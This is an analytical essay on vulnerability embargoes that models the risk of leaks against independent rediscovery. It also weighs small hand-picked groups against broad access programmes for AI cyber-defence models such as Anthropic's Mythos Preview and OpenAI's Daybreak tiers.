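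There may also have been an earlier, quieter leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, also dates the first attempts to 17 October. That was three days before the Hacker News post and two days before the list heard about the flaw, so neither can have been the source. Somebody who knew earlier may have leaked the flaw, or an outsider may have found it, since Chainguard had just shown that a company that knew where to look could do so in one night.

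### Leak or rediscovery

Leaks and independent rediscovery are competing risks, because whichever comes first ends the secrecy. Let Λ be the leak rate of the whole pool, which is Nλ if all recipients have the same rate, and let ρ be the rate at which outsiders find the flaw on their own. The chance that neither has happened by time t is exp(−(Λ + ρ)t). The chance of a leak in the next short interval dt is then Λdt. Adding these up from the start of the embargo to time T gives the chance that a leak comes first:

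P(leak first by T) = Λ/(Λ + ρ) × (1 − exp(−(Λ + ρ)T)).

The bracketed term after the multiplication sign is the chance that the secret is lost at all by time T. The fraction before it is the share of losses that come from leaks. Replacing Λ with ρ in the numerator gives the chance that rediscovery comes first.

The table uses 24 recipients at 1% a year each, so Λ is 0.24 a year, and a 14-day embargo.

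| Rediscoveries per finding per year (ρ) | Leak first | Rediscovery first | Secret lost either way | Secret lost, with 12 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 1.25 | 0.9% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 32.2% |

The lowest value of ρ illustrates the case of an obscure flaw that hardly anyone else is looking for. The other three are rough estimates from real cases. Openwall's log contains one clear case of an outsider making a flaw public, Dirty Frag, and one case in 4.0 years of embargo gives a ρ of 0.25. If every early publication except PHP's came from outsiders working independently, ρ would be 1.25.

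The value of 10 comes from PHP, where Wiz and Chainguard found the same problem within about 70 days of the first two reports on 11 August. Two discoveries in 70 days is about ten a year. That rate is probably too high for most flaws. Chainguard had a hint, and Wiz may have had one too, since the PHP Foundation describes only OpenAI's report as independent.

Halving the pool removes almost half the risk of losing the secret when ρ is low, but only about 1% of it when ρ is 10. Shortening the embargo would help much more in the second case. Cutting the embargo from 14 days to 7 would lower the risk from 32.5% to about 18%.

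The formula also gives the chance that a leak caused an early attack. If Λ and ρ stay constant, this chance is Λ/(Λ + ρ), regardless of when the attack comes. With Λ at 0.24, it is 83% for the obscure flaw and 2% for one that outsiders find ten times a year. Investigators who find an exploit in use before the patch should therefore ask how many other people were looking for the same flaw.

This works only if we know Λ. From the six early publications in Openwall's log, we can estimate the total, Λ + ρ, at about 1.5 a year, counting only losses that became public. To divide that total between leaks and rediscovery, we need to know what caused each early publication, and the causes of three are missing. The best estimate of λ is about 3% per member per year if all three were leaks by list members, and zero if none was.

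### AI and the rediscovery rate

AI has probably raised ρ considerably, and a flaw in PHP is one example. Daubois traces the faulty mechanism to PHP 5.3, released in 2009. A developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024, but nobody found a practical way to exploit it. Two teams then reported it on the same day in August 2026.

Part of the increase in ρ comes from where people choose to look, rather than from AI tools. Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme to find flaws in open-source software, so both teams had a reason to look at PHP that summer. Restricted programmes may themselves raise ρ if they direct many capable teams to the same critical software.

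Maintainers see the same thing in everyday reports. According to iTnews, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, told fellow developers that different groups now report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation tentatively suggested assuming that others can easily find any flaw that a language model found, and dropping embargoes for such flaws.

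Stanley also thought developers should avoid using language models to write patches for embargoed flaws. Another developer, Greg Dahlman, replied that 14 days is far shorter than the training cycle of a large model, so a model is unlikely to learn an embargoed flaw from one user and reveal it to another before the embargo ends. That is a good answer to the worry about patches, but an outsider could still give the same model the same code and ask it to look for flaws. Chainguard did roughly this with the PHP flaw, which Lorenc said his company found using a frontier AI model and a basic prompt.

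Duplicates may arrive within days, but few of the list's embargoes broke, probably because most people who rediscover a flaw report it instead of publishing or using it. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported their discoveries to the PHP team, and Chainguard helped test the fixes. If outsiders find a flaw ten times a year, but only one discovery in ten leads to publication or an attack, the rate of harmful rediscovery is one a year. However, everyone who finds the flaw and agrees to keep quiet could still leak it, so a high ρ also makes the early-access pool bigger.

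A hint can raise ρ too. Chainguard learned only that something was coming in PHP, and found the flaw by the next day. A capable model can search one named program much more thoroughly than it can search everything. Openwall's ban on hinting now matters nearly as much as its ban on sharing the finding itself. Even an advance warning without details, like OpenSSL's in 2016, would be riskier today.

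These are all individual cases, and people are more likely to notice a flaw that four teams find than one that nobody finds again. Counting duplicate reports would give a better estimate of ρ. Since July, the PHP security team has worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If it published the duplicates separately, with their dates, researchers could calculate how long a newly reported flaw usually stays unknown to everyone else.

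## Choosing between a small group and a broad programme

A smaller group leaks less often, but everyone outside it has only public information to work with. An organiser therefore has to weigh the protection each extra recipient brings against the harm from any leaks that recipient may cause.

### The admission rule

Let bₙ be the harm that admitting recipient n would prevent. Over a period T, that recipient adds λₙT expected leaks. If each leak does extra harm H, admitting the recipient is worthwhile when

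bₙ > λₙTH.

H is the harm per day multiplied by the number of days a leak lasts, minus the harm that would have happened anyway if someone else had found the flaw independently. If an outsider would have found the same flaw tomorrow, a leak today adds one day of harm.

For a single embargoed finding, only the first leak matters, so we should also multiply the right-hand side by the chance that nobody else leaks. This hardly changes the result for a small pool. But if a pool already has a 63% chance of leaking, another recipient adds only 37% as much risk as they would if nobody else could leak. Once a leak is almost certain, extra recipients add almost no risk, but the embargo also achieves little.

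The rule also ranks vendors for admission by protection divided by leak rate, highest first. A vendor with 1 million users and a leak rate of 0.2% a year should come before one with 3 million users and a rate of 1%.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 vendors have to ship a fix for the same flaw. The largest vendor's product runs on 10 million systems, the second largest's on 5 million, and the k-th largest's on 10 million divided by k. All 1,000 vendors together have about 75 million systems. Vendors told early have a fix ready on patch day, and the others need five more days. Telling the k-th vendor early therefore avoids 50 million divided by k system-days of exposure, where a system-day is one vulnerable system for one day.

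The embargo lasts 14 days, and each vendor has a 1% chance of leaking per year. A leak comes halfway through the embargo on average, so it exposes all 75 million systems for seven days, or 525 million system-days. Telling one more vendor adds an expected exposure of 0.01 × 14/365 × 525 million, or about 201,000 system-days. The protection exceeds this added exposure for the first 248 vendors.

| Change to the example | Expected cost per vendor, in system-days | Vendors worth telling |
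|---|---|---|
| None | 201,000 | 248 |
| 7-day embargo | 50,000 | 993 |
| 90-day embargo | 8.3 million | 6 |
| Leak rate of 5% a year | 1.0 million | 49 |
| Attackers find the flaw at a rate of 10 a year | 157,000 | 319 |
| Attackers find the flaw at a rate of one a week | 60,000 | 836 |
| Extra 0.1% chance of a leak at the handover | 726,000 | 68 |

Halving the embargo quadruples the best pool size, because it halves both the chance of a leak and the attacker's head start. This assumes that seven days is long enough to prepare a fix and that the risk of a leak builds up steadily. With the handover risk in the last row, halving the embargo raises the best pool size from 68 to only 159.

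The row for a 5% leak rate also applies when only the vendor being added is that insecure. If its leak rate is 5% and the other vendors' is 1%, it is worth telling only if it is among the 49 most widely used.

When attackers are close to finding the flaw themselves, a leak helps them less, so the organiser can justify telling more vendors. The effect is modest at ten rediscoveries a year, the highest estimate from the Linux and PHP cases, because most 14-day embargoes would still end before anyone found the flaw. It becomes large only when attackers need about a week to find the flaw.

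The figure of 248 depends on the assumed leak rate. At 0.1% a year, all 1,000 vendors would be worth telling, and at 10% only 24 would. The example also assumes that a system-day does the same harm after a leak as after publication. A spy agency that quietly uses a leaked flaw against a few targets would do much less harm, while a criminal group attacking systems that nobody can patch yet might do more.

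### Why the rule differs for tools

Early notice of a finding is useful once, when the patch comes out. A hosted tool is useful for as long as the recipient keeps working with it. If recipient n prevents harm at a rate of vₙ a year, its protection is vₙT, and T cancels out of the rule:

vₙ > λₙH.

Shortening a tool programme therefore gives no reason to admit more members. The decision depends instead on how much each member gets done per year, which involves more than finding flaws. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching what the models find. A member that finds 50 flaws a month and fixes five has a low vₙ and a growing store of findings about unfixed flaws that an attacker could steal.

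The developer can also use the rule to decide when a member should leave. A company's first scan of its old code will probably find more flaws than its tenth, so vₙ should fall over time. It needn't fall to zero, because many Glasswing partners also use the model to write patches and to check new software before release.

### The case for a small group

A few recipients usually account for most of the protection. In the worked example, the 50 largest vendors have 60% of the systems, while the 752 vendors below the cut-off have 19%. An organiser who stops at 50 gets most of the benefit with a twentieth of the expected leaks.

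A small group can also finish sooner. The worked example treated the number of vendors and the length of the embargo as separate choices, but an organiser who waits until everyone is ready has to wait for the slowest vendor. Suppose preparation times follow an exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, with a mean of three days. The slowest of five vendors then takes about seven days on average, and the slowest of 100 takes nearly 16. Going from five vendors to 100 therefore multiplies the expected number of leaks by 45, instead of by 20 as it would if the embargo stayed the same length. A fixed deadline like the Linux list's 14 days stops the embargo from growing with the group, but some vendors will miss it.

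Members of a small group have usually dealt with each other before, and an organiser can get to know the priorities of five organisations much better than those of 500. Leaks from a small group are also easier to investigate. If it takes two days to go through one recipient's logs and interview its staff, an investigator can cover five recipients in ten days but needs more than six months for 100. People who know they would quickly be investigated are probably more careful, which lowers the leak rate.

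The evidence for this last argument is weak. Microsoft identified the partner behind its 2012 leak in a programme with dozens of members, but it had the leaked code to work from. Close to 100 vendors knew about the PHP flaws in October 2026, when the first attempts to exploit them were made. Nobody appears to have publicly traced those attempts, but they may not have come from a leak.

US officials have opposed a larger pool, though apparently not for any of these reasons. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reported at the end of April 2026 that the administration disagreed with a plan to admit roughly 70 more organisations. It cited the Wall Street Journal's report that officials worried Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing down the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute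 limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic told reporters that "compute is not a constraint" and said it was still discussing new members with the government.

If the officials were right about capacity, the rule can account for it by counting the protection a newcomer adds minus the protection others lose when it slows them down. However, the objection did not last long. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new members, more than twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed, and said it had worked closely with the US government beforehand.

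### The case for a broad programme

Organisations left out of the early-access group still face attacks. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) rejected a hand-picked group, arguing that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wants to grant access by objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and plans to automate the checks over time. CERT/CC raises a similar problem with early notice of flaws, asking what criteria a coordinator should use to tell one service provider and not its competitor.

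The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, became the best-known example of a defender without access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA didn't have Mythos Preview, although the National Security Agency was using it and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly testing it. Bloomberg revealed the Discord group's access the same day. In response, Whizy Kim argued in Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* that a measured rollout doesn't work if the perimeter isn't secure.

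CISA's late access is a fair criticism of the perimeter, but it is weaker evidence about pool size. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what Mythos Preview could do. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios couldn't establish whether turmoil inside the agency had slowed its efforts to get access. When it got full access in June, the White House hadn't set clear parameters for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). CISA is valuable as a recipient mainly because it tells hospitals, utilities and others which problems to fix first, and it needs staff as well as access to do that.

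Small organisations have a stronger complaint. Anthropic chose most of the June members because an attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to pick the first few hundred, since it puts the highest bₙ first, but a town's water utility will never qualify. Such a utility mostly runs other companies' software and benefits when those companies fix it. But nobody else will find the mistakes in how it has set up its own systems.

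OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access and support, starting with US water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks and other organisations with little money for security. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI had already offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. Teams used that support to review their code and system settings and to test fixes without interrupting the water supply.

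Anthropic agrees that a hand-picked group is only a stage. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If 1% of 200,000 recipients leaked each year, there would be 2,000 leaks a year, and even at 0.01% there would be 20. Vetting is unlikely to prevent all leaks at that scale, so a programme that large is defensible only if a typical leak does little harm.

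### How much time secrecy buys

The case for a broad programme is stronger if attackers will soon have similar tools. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. That period began at the start of December 2026 and runs until June 2027, but much of the evidence on whether the forecast is correct is already available.

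One rival had nearly caught up before Anthropic made the forecast. At the end of April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results for a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A difference of one run in ten could easily be chance, and GPT-5.5 did better on a range of other hacking exercises. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. SC Media UK reported that by July GPT-5.6 had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn flaws into exploits.

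The evidence for "many" companies is weaker. SC Media UK also mentions a Chinese system whose founder called it "China's version of Mythos" and a Japanese one whose maker claims it matches Mythos Preview. The first description is a slogan, and the second claim is about engineering, science and reasoning rather than hacking.

Downloadable models matter more for leak risk, because attackers can run them without any developer watching. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models from February. On simulated network attacks, which require long chains of steps, it only matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the network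 result weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

AISI also warned that these gaps don't predict how soon a downloadable model will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually big jump. In June, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on benchmarks that mostly measure exploit building, which means the trend would have reached that level in about November. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. That would be March or April, around the time Mythos Preview appeared. This doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview, but it now looks likely that a downloadable model of that class will appear within Anthropic's window.

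Anthropic's closest rival therefore caught up sooner than Anthropic had forecast, but the forecast is roughly on course for models without safeguards. AISI's results suggest that downloadable models had not yet closed the gap in late June, a few weeks earlier, when Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that they had. Four months is little time to secure the world's software, though it is much longer than a 14-day embargo.

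GLM-5.3 has also made slow patching more dangerous. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the model built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. In the worked example, a vendor without early notice has no fix ready for five days. Each of those days now does more harm, which is a reason to tell more vendors in advance.

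For a tool, H shrinks as its lead over competitors shrinks. But Anthropic has released several newer models since Mythos Preview, and each improvement restores some of the lead. An organiser could limit the newest model to a small group and open older ones to far more people as competitors catch up.

### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI launched a broad programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, before Anthropic announced Glasswing. It launched alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) called the company's most capable model for cybersecurity. A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who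 uses them.

The access scheme is now part of a programme called Daybreak. By 3 September it had thousands of users across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, about ten times as many organisations as Glasswing had in June. It has since grown, and in November OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* announced that NATO's core institutions had access and had used as many as 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) in a month.

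Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of especially risky requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login, that the models completed in OpenAI's own test:

| Access | Users | Model in August 2026 | Risky requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anyone | GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
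| Daybreak Blue | Most approved defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen security requests | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Teams that research flaws, write exploits or attack systems with permission | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Applicants have to prove their identity, describe their work and make legal attestations, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since 1 September, it has required individual accounts to use hardware security keys. It may also limit the use of its more permissive models when it keeps no data, because it can see less of what users are doing. OpenAI's April action plan assigns tiers by trust, mission need and defensive impact. In the admission rule, trust corresponds to a low λₙ, and need and impact to a high bₙ.

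The tiers reduce the harm from a typical leak. Suppose a stolen Red login does one unit of harm and a stolen Blue login one-twentieth of a unit. If 1,900 of 2,000 organisations have Blue and 100 have Red, a leak rate of 1% a year gives about two units of expected harm a year, about the same as if 200 organisations all had Red. A programme can therefore be ten times as large without increasing the expected harm, if few members have the most permissive model.

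OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many members have Red, and one-twentieth may be too low. Blue's low completion rate applies to openly aggressive requests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding flaws in a codebase and writing them up. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. A Blue login would be quite useful to a thief who wants a list of unknown flaws.

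No leak or misuse of Daybreak access seems to have become public. Two thousand organisations with access from 3 September to 5 December make about 510 organisation-years, so a leak rate of 1% per organisation per year would have produced about five leaks on average. If every leak had become public, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.6% a year with 95% confidence. But a stolen login can go unnoticed, and OpenAI has no obligation to announce one. OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

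### Designs between the extremes

OpenAI's tiers are one of several ways to add recipients without a proportional rise in risk. Each way affects a different part of λₙTH.

| Design | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged admission | Recipients during the period when H is highest | Later members wait |
| Tiers of notice | T for most recipients, and the attacker's head start | Less time to prepare |
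| Less detail for some recipients | H | Weaker protection for their customers |
| Limits on people per recipient | The part of λ that grows with headcount | Fewer people to do the work |
| Shorter periods for everyone | T, and H for findings | Risk of faulty fixes |
| Stronger safeguards for most members | H | The model refuses some legitimate work |
| Access through approved firms | Number of recipients | One breach can expose many customers |

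Tiered notice looks best for findings. In the worked example, telling all 1,000 vendors 14 days ahead leads to an expected exposure of about 200 million system-days. Telling the top 50 at 14 days and the other 950 only three days ahead reduces this to about 19 million, less than half the exposure from telling just the top 248 at 14 days. The benefit depends on three days being enough for the smaller vendors, many of which could just package a fix that somebody else wrote. It also depends on how safely the finding is handed over. If each handover to a vendor added a 0.1% risk, only about the first 410 vendors would be worth telling, even three days ahead.

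Admitting recipients in stages works well for tools, because a leak early in the developer's lead does harm for longer. Suppose a leaked copy helps attackers until comparable models become freely available seven months after launch. If 150 recipients join two months after launch instead of on the first day, the expected harm from their leaks falls by about half, although they lose only two of the seven months of access. Glasswing's June expansion followed a similar schedule, coming about eight weeks after launch. The reduction is smaller for hosted access, because a developer that notices a stolen login within weeks can cut it off whether it was stolen early or late.

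Sending less detail is probably less effective than it was a year ago. If a vague description shortens attackers' seven-day head start by three days, the number of vendors worth telling rises from 248 to about 430. If it shortens the head start by only one day, the number is about 290. Chainguard needed one night to find the PHP flaw after a hint, so 290 seems more realistic for flaws that AI models can find. Customers also lose some protection when their security company gets a vaguer description.

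Limiting the number of cleared staff at each vendor has a modest effect unless insiders are the main risk. Suppose each vendor has a 1% leak rate, with half the risk from break-ins and half from its 50 cleared staff. Cutting the staff to 25 lowers the rate to 0.75%, which raises the number of vendors worth telling from 248 to 331. Halving the embargo would have a much larger effect, if the vendors could still write a good fix in time.

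Giving approved firms access does the most to protect small organisations without admitting them to the programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, that can use its models on their customers' systems without giving the customers access. If one of these firms serves 100 water utilities, the programme gains one recipient instead of 100, and the utilities don't need to hire staff who know how to use the model. But a breach at that firm could expose flaws in all 100 utilities, so it should delete each finding once the utility has fixed the flaw.
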